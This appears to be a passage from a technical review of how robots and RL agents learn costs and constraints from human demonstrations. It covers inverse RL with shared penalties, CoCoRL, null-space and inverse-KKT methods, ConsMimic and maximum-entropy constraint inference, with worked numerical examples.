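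Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward much as Amin and colleagues do, and call the unknown shared part the "common-sense" reward. They find that IRL on a single task can train an agent successfully and still learn a reward that fails to teach a new agent the desired behaviour. Training on several tasks together solved this problem. That makes sense if the learned cost was including task-specific motives, because a cost function that has to explain deliveries to both the north and the south cannot be low only in the north. But training on several tasks does not correct a wrong magnitude, as the best fit to tasks 1 and 2 shows.

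Demonstrations barely constrain the cost of places that none of them visited. Under the maximum-entropy model, raising the cost of a cell that no demonstrator crossed makes other routes through it less probable and the demonstrations more probable, and the data set no upper limit on that cost. The false obstacles at the edge of Wulfmeier and colleagues' maps arose in this way. If no plausible alternative route crosses the cell, its cost has almost no effect on the fit, so it keeps whatever value the learning algorithm happened to give it.

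This is an old problem in robotics. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. A neural network learned the cost from these demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, while the robot improved its policy for the current cost. When the target cup was in a new position, the robot succeeded in 84.7% of attempts if it continued learning the cost and policy together, but in only 34% if it reused the learned cost and learned a new policy from scratch. With the dish, both methods succeeded every time.

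Finn and colleagues concluded that in complex tasks the learned costs explained the demonstrations only locally. They suspected that the demonstrations covered too few of the ways the task could vary, and that attempts at the new position helped the network better distinguish success from failure. They suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which gives up the transfer that a shared cost is meant to provide. Their percentages are a decade old and come from one robot and two cup positions. Their cost also had to describe the whole task, which is harder than describing one rule. However, moving a cup is a much smaller change than giving a robot a different job.

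### One state and two actions

Fitting a common penalty to tasks 1 and 2 fails because the penalty is the same for every marked cell. Lindner and colleagues use a decision problem with one state and two actions to prove that even a more flexible cost, with a separate value for every state and action, cannot always reproduce what the demonstrators did.

Suppose a robot makes a single delivery at night and has to pass one of two sleeping households. Action $a_1$ passes the first household and $a_2$ passes the second. Passing a household imposes a cost of 1 on it and 0 on the other, and each household accepts an expected cost of at most ½. The robot may therefore choose each action with probability at most ½. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the only feasible policy is a fair coin toss.

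Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that sees the coin toss and applies ordinary IRL, with no notion of a constraint. It states that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could return has optimal policies that break the constraints. Here is the proof:

1. IRL has to return a reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal.
2. A coin toss between two actions is optimal only if both actions earn the same reward. Otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the better one.
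3. If both actions earn the same reward, always taking $a_1$ is optimal too. But that gives the first household an expected cost of 1, which is twice its limit.

Proposition 2 concerns a shared cost, and it holds even if the learner knows the reward of every task. Without further assumptions, there may be no cost function $\hat c$ that makes the demonstrated policies optimal in two tasks at once. Suppose that in one task both actions pay 1, and in another $a_1$ pays 0 and $a_2$ pays 1. The constraints are the same, so the best feasible policy is the coin toss in both tasks. To make it optimal without constraints, the actions have to be equally good after subtracting $\hat c$:

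$$1-\hat c(a_1)=1-\hat c(a_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0-\hat c(a_1)=1-\hat c(a_2).$$

The first task's equation requires the two costs to be equal, but the second's requires $\hat c(a_2)$ to be larger than $\hat c(a_1)$ by 1. No shared cost can satisfy both equations, however much data the learner has.

One objection is that the proof relies on an unusual kind of problem, in which the policy randomises and the limits apply to expected costs. Most rules that people give to robots are not like that. Someone who says "at most one flower bed per trip" is not thinking of a coin toss or an average. If the two households' limits applied to every delivery, no policy would meet them, and there would be nothing to demonstrate. The coin toss is also still one of the optimal policies in Proposition 1, so the robot breaks the rule only if it chooses a different optimal policy that violates it.

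The objection does not apply to tasks 1 and 2 on the flower-bed map, which need neither randomisation nor an expected-cost limit. The rule applies to every trip and the best permitted policy is to take B, but no $w$ makes the robot choose B in both tasks. The failure does not depend on a tie either, since at $w=2$ the robot prefers A in task 2 by 16 points.

Task 4 would be a weaker answer because its result depends on the kind of limit. If the owner only wanted an average of at most one bed per trip, the best policy would be to take A on a third of the trips and C on the rest. This gives an average reward of 9.27, compared with 9 for B. A and C score equally after a penalty of about 0.37, so that penalty would at least be compatible with the mixture, as Lagrangian duality predicts. In tasks 1 and 2, B is the best policy under both kinds of limit.

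The map example is less general than Proposition 2, which rules out every function of state and action. If the designers could set a separate penalty for each cell, they could assign 1,000 to a flower bed that only A crosses and zero to the others, and the robot would take B in all four tasks. But these penalties depend on the routes on one map. With different destinations, that bed might be the only one on the best permitted route, and the robot would avoid it for no reason.

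### Gridworlds and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues also tested learned penalties in simulation, comparing three versions of IRL with their own method, CoCoRL. CoCoRL restricts the agent to weighted averages of the demonstrated behaviour. All the methods learned from demonstrators who had different rewards but obeyed the same constraints.

Known Reward IRL is the closest to the shared-cost design. It receives each demonstrator's true reward, which the other methods lack, and learns only the shared penalty. Shared Reward IRL learns the shared penalty and a separate reward for each demonstrator at the same time. Average IRL infers a complete reward from each demonstrator, averages these rewards, and adds the result to the new task's reward. This works only if the demonstrators' individual aims cancel out in the average, and they would not if everyone were delivering to the north.

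In the maximum-entropy version of Shared Reward IRL, the size of the penalty depends partly on the ratio of two learning rates. At each step, the algorithm corrects the demonstrator's own reward at one rate and the shared penalty at the other. Both start at zero and receive the same corrections, so the penalty always equals the sum of the individual rewards multiplied by that ratio. Doubling the ratio changes the division between task and rule even when the demonstrations are the same.

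The first simulations used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells. Four constraints restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. The researchers repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and tested the learned penalties and constraints in three conditions. In one, the rewards came from the same distribution as in training. In another, the goals were in new places. In the last, the agent had sometimes moved at random during training but always moved as intended in the test.

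CoCoRL produced safe policies in all three conditions, and its return approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. In the main comparison, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies. They came closest when nothing changed between training and test, but even then they often violated the constraints. An idealised imitator, which picked the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, matched CoCoRL except when the effects of actions changed, in which case it was unsafe.

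In a separate plot for the unchanged condition, Known Reward IRL earned a high return but broke the constraints. Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL were unsafe with few demonstrations. With more, they became safe but earned less than the constraints allowed. This seems to conflict with the statement that no IRL method learned safe policies. The statement still holds for Known Reward IRL, which broke the constraints even though it knew the demonstrators' rewards exactly, so a lack of information about rewards cannot fully explain why IRL was unsafe.

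The choice of IRL algorithm does not explain the failures either. On smaller, 3 by 3 grids, Lindner and colleagues also tried maximum-margin IRL, which uses Ng and Russell's heuristic to choose among reward functions. It earned slightly more reward than the maximum-entropy version but was less safe. In tests with a single state, every CoCoRL solution was safe. CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference.

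The second set of simulations is closer to a change of task. A car approaches a four-way intersection, where it can turn left, turn right or go straight. The simulated drivers differ in their destinations and their preferences about speed and heading, but they share four constraints. They may exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of time steps, be too close to another car in at most 20%, leave the road in at most 10% and be in a collision in at most 5%. For the transfer test, the methods learned only from left and right turns, and the researchers then rewarded the car for going straight. They used five random seeds.

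The IRL policies earned a decent return but tended to be unsafe, and they violated the constraints substantially more often when the task changed to going straight. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty's magnitude is probably no longer correct for the new reward, though they do not test this by rescaling the penalty. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which lower the return anyway, but disregarded the speed limit and the distance to other cars, where obeying the rule reduces the reward. A penalty that is too small would produce this pattern, because its magnitude matters only where the task reward favours breaking the rule.

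Absorbed motives are a less likely explanation here. To infer constraints at the intersection, the researchers used only four features, one for each kind of violation. If the IRL methods used the same four features, the learned penalty could not represent a preference for turning left or right.

CoCoRL was consistently safe at the intersection and reached a high return with about 200 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, however, it permitted so little behaviour that the planner sometimes found no permitted policy. A default controller then stopped the car before the intersection, for zero return. The idealised imitator did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks because it did not have to search for a policy, but it did much worse when it had to go straight, which no demonstrator had done. In another test, where the methods learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive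 ones, CoCoRL remained safe but the imitator did not.

The comparison favors CoCoRL in one respect, because the simulated drivers obeyed limits on expected costs, the form of rule CoCoRL assumes. Human drivers may weigh a little speeding against being late, which a penalty would describe better. The intersection results also come from only five seeds, so they are better evidence that learned penalties can fail in this way than of how often they do.

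In both simulations, the agents that failed mostly broke rules while earning a decent return, like the robot taking A in task 2. These failures support the claim that a fixed penalty can be too weak for a new task. They are much weaker evidence that a shared cost can overwhelm the task, as it does in task 3. The closest result comes from the gridworlds, where Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL became safe but earned too little, though the distribution of tasks had not changed. Experiments in which a cost for human-like behaviour made agents worse at their tasks test more directly whether a shared cost can overwhelm the task.

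## Making the task the constraint

If fetching a cup earns a robot 1 point and every way of reaching for it has a learned discomfort cost of at least 2, the robot scores best by standing still. The designers can prevent this by making the task the constraint, so that the learned cost only ranks the trajectories that fetch the cup. For task $k$ the problem is

$$\min_\tau\; \hat c(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_k(\tau)=0,\quad g_k(\tau)\le 0.$$

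Here $h_k$ lists quantities that must be zero, such as the distance between the hand and the cup's handle at the end of the reach. $g_k$ lists quantities that must not be positive, such as the tilt of a full cup minus 10 degrees. Mainprice and colleagues used this kind of structure when they fixed where each reach ended in their predictions. Multiplying $\hat c$ by 100 does not change the best trajectory, so the overall scale of the cost, which demonstrations do not determine, no longer matters, although the relative weights of the concerns inside $\hat c$ still do.

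A penalty for missing the handle would be weaker than a condition that the hand must reach it. Suppose the handle is 60 cm away, the most comfortable reach is 40 cm, and the planner picks the reach $x$ that minimises $9(60-x)^2+(x-40)^2$. The minimum is at 58 cm, so the hand stops 2 cm short of the handle. Raising the penalty weight from 9 to 99 brings the hand to 59.8 cm, which is still short.

In *Inference based Trajectory Optimization for Imitation based Grasping*, Jain and Martinez-Cantin (2010) proposed such a compromise for the humanoid robot iCub, adding up weighted costs for missing the grasp point, hitting obstacles, exceeding joint limits and departing from human movement. They handle collisions with a very large weight but call other weights trickier to set, because small differences in priority can produce completely different trajectories. Their preliminary trials left out the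 imitation cost and so don't show how it would have affected the grasp.

How much freedom the constraints leave depends on the robot and the task. Six numbers describe the pose of a hand, three for its position and three for its orientation. An arm with seven joints that must hold its hand in one exact pose therefore has $7-6=1$ degree of freedom left, except in special postures such as a fully stretched arm. People can feel this freedom by pressing a palm flat on a table and swinging the elbow up and down.

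Let $\varphi$ be the elbow's angle in degrees from its lowest position, and suppose the learned cost is $(\varphi-20)^2$. The planner puts the elbow at 20 degrees. If a cupboard door blocks every angle below 35, the planner picks 35, even if the cost is doubled. If the glass is round and has no handle, the hand can approach from any side, so the task fixes only five numbers and the learned cost determines the remaining two degrees of freedom. If the constraint applies only at the moment of grasping, the learned cost also determines the whole route to the glass.

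### Learning from the movement that the task leaves free

The same division also helps in learning the cost. In the previous section, a learner trained only on deliveries to the north assigned a low cost to northern cells. It would not need to if it could first remove the part of the movement that the task explains.

For an arm, simple algebra does this. Let $\dot q$ be the speeds of the joints and $\dot x$ the velocity of the hand, with $\dot x=A\dot q$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the arm's posture. Every joint movement that produces the required hand velocity has the form

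$$\dot q=A^{\dagger}\dot x+Na,\qquad N=I-A^{\dagger}A.$$

The term $A^{\dagger}\dot x$ is the smallest joint movement that does the task. The vector $a$ can be any joint movement, because $N$ removes the part that would move the hand. Roboticists call the remaining movements the *null space* of the task.

If an arm has two joints and its hand velocity is the sum of the joint velocities, a person can move the hand at 2 by turning the joints at 3 and −1. The smallest joint velocities that produce the same hand velocity are 1 and 1, which leaves a remainder of 2 and −2. The remainder cancels at the hand, so the task cannot explain it, but it may show which posture the person prefers.

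Howard, Gienger and colleagues, in *Learning Utility Surfaces for Movement Selection*, turn such remainders into a cost function. They assume that the demonstrator moves downhill on the cost at every moment, as far as the task allows, with $a=-\alpha\nabla \hat c(q)$ for some constant $\alpha$. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Split the recorded motion into the task part and the remainder.
2. Read each small step of the remainder as a slope. The step points downhill, and a longer step means a steeper slope.
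3. Add up the changes along the trajectory. If successive steps measure 4, 2 and 1 degrees, the cost falls by 16, 4 and 1 in arbitrary units, because each fall is the slope times the length of the step. Starting from zero, the costs are 0, −16, −20 and −21.
4. Line up the trajectories. Each one starts from an arbitrary value, but the cost must be the same wherever two trajectories cross, so the learner shifts one of them up or down until they agree.
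5. Fit a smooth function to all the points, which gives a cost for postures between the recorded ones.

As in other IRL methods, the scale and zero point of the learned cost remain unknown, but this does not affect a planner that uses the cost only within the null space.

The tests used a simulated arm with three joints moving in a plane, and the learner had to recover a cost equal to the squared distance from a preferred posture. In the easier tests, the learner received cost values directly. After the learner had trained on 250 trajectories of 20 points each, the arm used the learned cost to trace a figure of eight, and its joints moved much as they did under the true cost. The match became less steady as the arm repeated the loop. In a variant with an obstacle cost, the arm kept its hand in place and moved the rest of itself away from an approaching object.

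The harder test, inferring the cost from movement alone, also worked. The round shape of the true cost began to appear after 20 trajectories. But in that test the hand stayed still while the arm settled into a comfortable posture, so there was no task part to remove. Howard and colleagues left moving hands to future work because the task's own motion would introduce errors into step 3. They also assumed that the cost affects movement immediately, so their method would infer the wrong cost from a person who accepts an awkward posture now to avoid a worse one later. Ordinary IRL allows for such planning.

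The split also requires knowing what the task fixes. *Learning Null Space Projections in Operational Space Formulation* (Lin and Howard, 2016) gives the example of someone picking up a glass of water. The person presumably keeps the glass upright because the task requires it, but the hand's position could be part of the task or just comfortable. A learner that misclassifies the position will treat a habit as a requirement, or the reverse.

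Their method estimates the constraint from the data. It assumes that the demonstrator's preferences $\pi$ stay the same while the task motion varies, which is close to the idea of a shared cost. After estimating the task part $u^{ts}$ and the remainder $u^{ns}$ of each movement, it looks for the $N$ that minimises

$$\sum_n \big\|u^{ns}_n-Nu^{ns}_n\big\|^2+\big\|Nu^{ts}_n\big\|^2.$$

Both terms are necessary. The first requires the remainder to lie within the freedom that $N$ allows, but an $N$ with too few constraints also satisfies this. The second requires $N$ to remove the task part, but an $N$ with too many constraints also does so. Together they identify the right number of constraints, provided the movements are varied enough.

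Two later works build on this approach. Zhao's *A Library for Constraint Consistent Learning* (2018) offers software for the split. It assumes that the task constraint is consistent across the data, so recordings of wiping and pouring would probably need separate treatment. *Exploiting Ergonomic Priors in Human-to-Robot Task Transfer* (2020) learns the constraint from a person's demonstrations and reproduces the task on Sawyer, a seven-joint robot arm. A robot with a different body cannot copy a person's joint movements, so it helps to know which parts of the movement the task requires.

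### Doors, drawers and boxes

Opening a door involves another kind of constraint because the gripper must stay on the handle while the handle moves. A learner that ignores this contact may wrongly attribute the hand's curved path to a preference for arcs. In *Inverse KKT*, Englert, Vien and Toussaint avoid this error by assuming that each demonstration solves a constrained optimisation problem. They treat contacts as equality constraints because minimising a distance does not guarantee that it reaches zero, as the 58 cm reach illustrates.

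The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for a constrained optimum. At such an optimum, every small change that would lower the cost also breaks a constraint. The cost is a weighted sum of squared features, $f_w(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\phi_i(\tau)^2$, where the features measure things like acceleration or the hand's position relative to an object. If $A$ now holds the gradients of the constraints that are active along a demonstration, the main condition is

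$$\nabla f_w(\tau)+A^{\top}\lambda=0\quad\text{for some multipliers }\lambda,$$

which is equivalent to $N\nabla f_w(\tau)=0$ with the same formula for $N$ as before. In other words, the cost has no slope left in any direction that the constraints permit. This applies to the whole trajectory at once, so unlike the null-space method it allows for planning ahead.

Demonstrations $\hat\tau_d$ rarely pass the test exactly, so the learner chooses the weights that come closest:

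$$\min_{w}\;\sum_d\big\|N_d\nabla f_w(\hat\tau_d)\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The last condition rules out the useless solution in which all weights are zero. The gradient is linear in $w$, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The learner never has to plan a trajectory during training, whereas many other IRL methods have to do so repeatedly.

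A small simulation compares inverse KKT, which makes contact a constraint, with a method that puts contact in the cost. A point had to touch a line on its way to a goal. Both methods learned from four motions and then produced eight new ones. The other method missed the line by about 0.001 in total, while inverse KKT touched it to within rounding error. Inverse KKT was also somewhat closer to the reference on the new motions, with an error of 0.47 against 0.65, although it had fitted the training motions less closely.

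In a simulation of sliding a box across a table, inverse KKT learned 537 parameters from three synthetic demonstrations. It took 49 seconds, while a method that kept proposing weights and replanning took almost two hours and ended with a larger error. The simulation checked only the geometry of the movement, not the physics of sliding.

Englert and colleagues also used a real PR2, a two-armed robot. They twice guided one arm by hand through turning a door's handle and opening the door. The robot could then open the door from other starting positions and to other angles. With two demonstrations on two drawers, it learned to close all four drawers in a shelf.

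These trials show that a cost learned within constraints can adapt to a new door angle or another drawer. They don't show that one cost can serve both doors and drawers, because the robot learned a separate cost for each. Part of the task also remained in the cost, since the constraints enforced the grip on the handle but the door's final position was only a weighted feature.

The method is also sensitive to error. In a simulated reaching task, random noise with a standard deviation above 0.00002 distorted the learned weights so much that the arm missed its target by more than a centimetre. The designers must also supply the constraints. They can look for features that have the same value in every demonstration, but with only two demonstrations, a feature may match by chance.

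### When human-like movement gets in the way

In these experiments the task was a matter of geometry. Many robots and game agents instead have a task reward with no obvious finishing line, such as collecting points or walking at a commanded speed. The designers can still protect the task by requiring a fraction $\alpha$ of the best return $G^\star$ that the agent has achieved:

$$\min_\pi\; J_{\hat c}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_r(\pi)\ge\alpha\, G^\star.$$

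Multiplying the task reward by ten also multiplies $G^\star$ by ten, so the same policies remain feasible.

Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, used this formulation to stop agents in 3D games from shaking and spinning. Such agents can score well while jerking left and right as no human player does. The researchers counted changes of direction within eight consecutive actions as shaking, and full turns as spinning. They constrained the score rather than the amount of shaking because some shaking helps an agent find things, and nobody knows beforehand how much the agent needs. They recommend $\alpha=0.8$.

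In practice their main algorithm gives shaking and spinning a penalty whose weight follows the agent's recent average score $V$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{W}{1+e^{-(V-V_{th})/h}},$$

where $V_{th}$ is the threshold, $W$ the largest weight and $h$ sets how sharply the weight rises. A beginner scores far below the threshold and learns almost without a penalty. At the threshold the weight is half its maximum, and it keeps rising as the agent improves. This discourages the agent from falling below the threshold but cannot guarantee that it stays above.

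In Banana Collector, where agents gather yellow bananas and avoid blue ones, an agent with a constant penalty weight of 1 scored clearly lowest of the four agents tested. It almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training it spun about as much as an agent with no penalty. Ho and colleagues think that the shaking cost dominated its objective. Two agents with adaptive weights scored nearly as well as the unpenalised agent and almost never spun. All four agents scored higher than the eight human players.

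The adaptive method also kept scores close to the unpenalised level in two of four further games, one about collecting objects and one about keys and doors. In the third, a laser-tag game, all the agents improved steadily. In the fourth, where the agent searches for a hidden platform, the adaptive agent did better than the constant-weight agent but worse than the unpenalised one, and its score fluctuated. Each time the agent did well, the penalty rose and discouraged the turning it needed to find the platform, so the score fell again.

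Each result comes from only three training runs, and people designed these costs by hand. The experiments show that a fixed weight on human-like behaviour can harm an agent's performance, but they do not show that a learned cost does so.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, provide the more direct test. They wanted robots to move in the style of recorded motion even where the recordings did not suit the task. For walking robots, they trained a neural network to distinguish recorded movements from the robot's own, and the robot earns a style reward when the network classifies its movements as recorded. For a robot arm, the style reward measures how closely the arm follows a demonstrated path.

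Their system, ConsMimic, first needs a value for $G^\star$. If the value is too high, the constraint is impossible to meet, and if it is too low, the robot can meet the constraint while doing the task badly. Training therefore begins with a warm-up phase in which the style reward has no weight. ConsMimic initially sets $G^\star$ to the average return of the resulting policy, then raises it whenever the robot does better.

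After the warm-up, the robot learns both objectives. Separate networks estimate how much each action improves the task return and the style return. ConsMimic puts the two estimates on a common scale, then weights the task estimate by $\sigma(\lambda)$ and the style estimate by $1-\sigma(\lambda)$, where $\sigma(\lambda)=1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$. At $\lambda=2$, the task gets 88% of the weight. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the task return is below $\alpha G^\star$ and falls when it is above. This bounded mixture makes training more stable, but it doesn't solve the constrained problem exactly.

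The researchers tried six simulated tasks with three robots, using five random seeds for each:

| Robot | Task | Demonstrated motion |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Reach a target pose | A wavy path |
| ANYmal-D, four legs | Walk forwards; walk sideways | Mainly forward trotting |
| GR1 humanoid | Walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones | Motion recorded on flat ground |

ConsMimic was compared with training without a style reward and with training in which the style reward made up a fixed 0.2 or 0.5 of the total weight. With a weight of 0.5, the robots imitated the recordings best, but the humanoid failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. Flat-ground walking is a poor model for climbing stairs, and this weight gave it too much influence. ConsMimic came close to the task return of training without a style reward, and it imitated the recordings better than any other method that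 could do the tasks.

This is the clearest evidence here that a learned style cost can overwhelm a task, as the flower-bed penalty did in task 3. It is evidence about the weight on the style cost more than about the cost function, because the walking robots' style reward keeps changing as the robot learns. A designer who froze one cost function on flat ground and reused it on stairs might get better or worse results.

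Designers could use the threshold $\alpha$ to control how closely the robot followed a demonstration. At $\alpha=1$ the Franka arm did not follow the wavy demonstration, at 0.9 it followed some of it, and at 0.8 it followed it fully. On a real ANYmal walking at 2 metres per second, the ConsMimic policy used 1,143 joules of mechanical energy per run, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules used by the policy without style. The standard deviations were about 450 and 515, so this difference is uncertain. Each foot also spent longer in the air with ConsMimic, 0.37 seconds instead of 0.28, which is a clearer difference.

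Fixed weights are still in use. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) gives style a weight of 1.75 and the task a weight of 1, but applies the style reward only to the robot's base and legs. This leaves the arms free to push the cart and avoids part of the conflict between style and task. *DAMP* (2026) also sums task and style rewards for a humanoid, but adjusts their balance during training. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) reports that robots trained for several tasks often struggle to combine accurate speed with complex skills.

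A cost term for human-like movement is sometimes unnecessary. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm that points, tracks targets and presses buttons. They varied the weights of a bonus for success, a penalty for distance and a cost for muscular effort. The distance penalty was essential for guiding the arm, while the effort cost was optional and helped only at a suitable scale. They advise leaving out the effort cost unless the arm trembles, which makes sense because each change to the reward can take 12 to 72 hours of training.

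### Human-likeness as the constraint

A designer could also reverse the arrangement, making human-like behaviour the constraint and maximising the task reward within it. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated hand that opens doors, hammers nails, twirls a pen and moves a ball. The system compresses human demonstrations into a limited set of short action sequences, adapted to the current state. The agent can choose only from these sequences, so it cannot shake or spin if the demonstrators never did, however large the reward.

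Guo and colleagues report more success at the tasks and more human-like movement, and evaluators found it hard to tell the agents from people. However, the demonstrations came from the same four tasks the agents had to do. A humanoid limited to actions demonstrated on flat ground might be unable to climb stairs. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) follows up this work, using a similar procedure with 22 evaluators. Its clips came from each agent's best five of 25 trajectories, ranked by success and human-likeness, so the evaluators did not see typical behaviour.

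The choice between the two arrangements depends on which failure is worse. A delivery robot that climbs the stairs awkwardly is still useful, so its task should be the constraint. A game character that wins by spinning may spoil the game, which is a reason to constrain its behaviour instead.

### What a pass mark leaves open

Making the task the constraint works best when anyone can check whether the robot has completed the task, for example by seeing whether the cup is in its hand. "Tidy the living room" has no such test, and a designer who invents one may make it too easy to pass or leave out something the owner cares about.

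A threshold on the return avoids having to define success, but someone still has to choose what fraction of the best return to require. Suppose the robot on the flower-bed map must earn at least 80% of the best pay on each trip while crossing as few beds as possible. It takes path B in tasks 1 to 3 and path C in task 4, and never breaks the rule of at most one bed per trip. At 85%, only path A pays enough in tasks 1 to 3, so the robot drives over three beds each time. At 50%, it takes C in every task and gives up pay that B would have earned within the rule. The 80% threshold works only by luck, because it has no connection to the rule about flower beds.

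Because the threshold applies to an average, a robot held to 80% of a perfect score could meet it and still fail to fetch the cup one time in five. Each new task also requires finding $G^\star$, which ConsMimic does by first training the robot on the task alone. A household robot that gets a new job every hour may not have time for this training.

The learned cost determines whatever the constraints leave open. If the designers require only that the cup arrives, and the robot learned its cost from demonstrations with empty cups, it may tilt a full one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ConsMimic does not separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones, so it can copy a bad habit whenever the task return allows it. A robot with no deadline may also take an hour to fetch a cup because the slow route is slightly more comfortable. To prevent this, the designers would have to foresee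 the problem and add a time limit.

The guarantee that the cost can't outweigh the task also means that the robot will complete the task even if it has to do a lot of damage. If the only way to the cup is through a stack of ten plates, the robot breaks all ten, however high the learned cost of a broken plate, because every feasible trajectory breaks them. To make the robot stop and leave the cup where it is, the designers need a limit on broken plates that applies in every task.

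## Making the shared rules the constraint

A limit on broken plates rules out some plans without changing the reward for each job. Owners often forget to state such limits, so the designers have to infer them from what people do.

Suppose a robot watches a woman carry plates from the sink to the cupboard, and she always walks around one patch of floor even though the straight line is shorter. If the robot knows that she wants a short walk, it can conclude that something keeps her off the patch, even if it never finds out that the tiles there are slippery. If it didn't know what she wanted, it couldn't rule out that she enjoys passing the window. It also has to assume that she noticed the shorter way.

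The tiles are just as slippery for someone laying the table, so the rule also applies to other jobs. But her detour does not show which part of the shorter walk she was avoiding.

### Cheaper paths that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They give it the cost the demonstrator was minimising in each task, such as the distance walked, as well as where each trajectory has to start and end and how the agent can move. They chose not to represent the rule as a penalty, because then you can't tell whether a person made a movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task at a lower cost.

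1. For each demonstration, the learner samples other trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the known limits on movement and cost less. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these must break the unknown rule.
2. It divides the floor into cells and gives each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the rule forbids the cell and 0 if not.
3. It looks for values under which no demonstration crosses a forbidden cell and every cheaper trajectory crosses at least one:

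$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1.$$

This is an integer program, a type of problem that has standard solvers. The cells can divide up space or another quantity, such as the tilt of a cup.

Step 1 samples trajectories using a method called *hit-and-run*. It treats each trajectory as a point in a space with many dimensions, picks a random direction, and moves a random distance that keeps the trajectory's cost below the demonstration's. It then repeats this from the new point. In the long run, the samples evenly cover the set of trajectories with lower cost than the demonstration.

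If a lower-cost walk crosses ten cells that are not in the demonstration, the learner can infer only that at least one of the ten is forbidden. The learner gets more information by changing only a short piece of the demonstration. If changing a single point lowers the cost, the new point must lie in a forbidden cell.

Several sets of forbidden cells may fit the data. To find the cells that are forbidden in all of these sets, the learner tests each cell that no demonstration crossed. It constrains the cell to be safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If there is no solution, the cell must be forbidden.

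Chou and colleagues use a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area to show why the lower-cost trajectories are useful. Before any demonstration, there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

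More demonstrations would not have separated the last three sets, because the sets differ in two cells and no task on this grid has a shorter path that crosses only one of them.

More generally, Chou and colleagues prove that such a learner can be sure only about an outer shell of the forbidden area, no thicker than the longest step the agent can take. Anyone walking to the middle of a slippery patch has to cross its edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why nobody goes to the middle. This limit matters little for a robot that moves like the demonstrators, because it has to cross the edge too, but a robot with a longer stride could step over the edge into a part the learner never marked as forbidden.

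The demonstrations do not have to be perfect, but imperfect ones weaken the inference. In a test where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, the researchers treated any path with a cost below 90% of the driver's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily to zero, so a path with a cost 5% lower than the driver's had a probability of one half. As the researchers expected, the resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

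### The most probable rule

The integer program can leave many rules standing without saying which is more plausible. Scobee and Sastry rank them with the maximum-entropy model. For a set of constraints $C$ that permits all $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, the probability of the demonstrations is

$$P(\text{demonstrations}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{r(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{r(\tau)}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ permits. A constraint cannot change the numerator, because the task reward is known. It can only make $Z(C)$ smaller. So the most probable constraint is the one that removes the trajectories people would otherwise have been most likely to take, without removing any that they did take.

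Suppose the walk across the patch is worth 10, the way round by the window 9, and the way round by the stove 8. With no rule, a person takes these routes with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The woman goes by the window five times in a row, which would then have a probability of only 0.0009. If a rule forbids the patch, the probability rises to 0.21. If a rule forbids the stove route instead, it rises only to 0.0014, because few people would go that way anyway.

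A rule that forbids both the patch and the stove has the highest probability, 1. The same problem arises whenever the learner may choose any constraint, because the most probable one always forbids everything that nobody demonstrated.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding small constraints one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. The learner computes the probability that an unconstrained person would violate each candidate, discards those that conflict with a demonstration, and adds the remaining candidate with the highest probability. Then it recomputes the probabilities and repeats until the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen minimum. After any number of rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

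They measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed behaviour match. In the kitchen example, forbidding the patch lowers the divergence by 1.09, and then forbidding the stove lowers it by another 0.31. If each new constraint must lower the divergence by at least 0.5, the learner stops after the patch. With a minimum of 0.1, the value they chose for their tests, it also forbids the stove.

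On a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the method found the constraints that shaped the route to the goal but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would have moved that way even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations didn't reveal the constraint. The omission is harmless in that task, but a robot sent to the opposite corner would break the rule.

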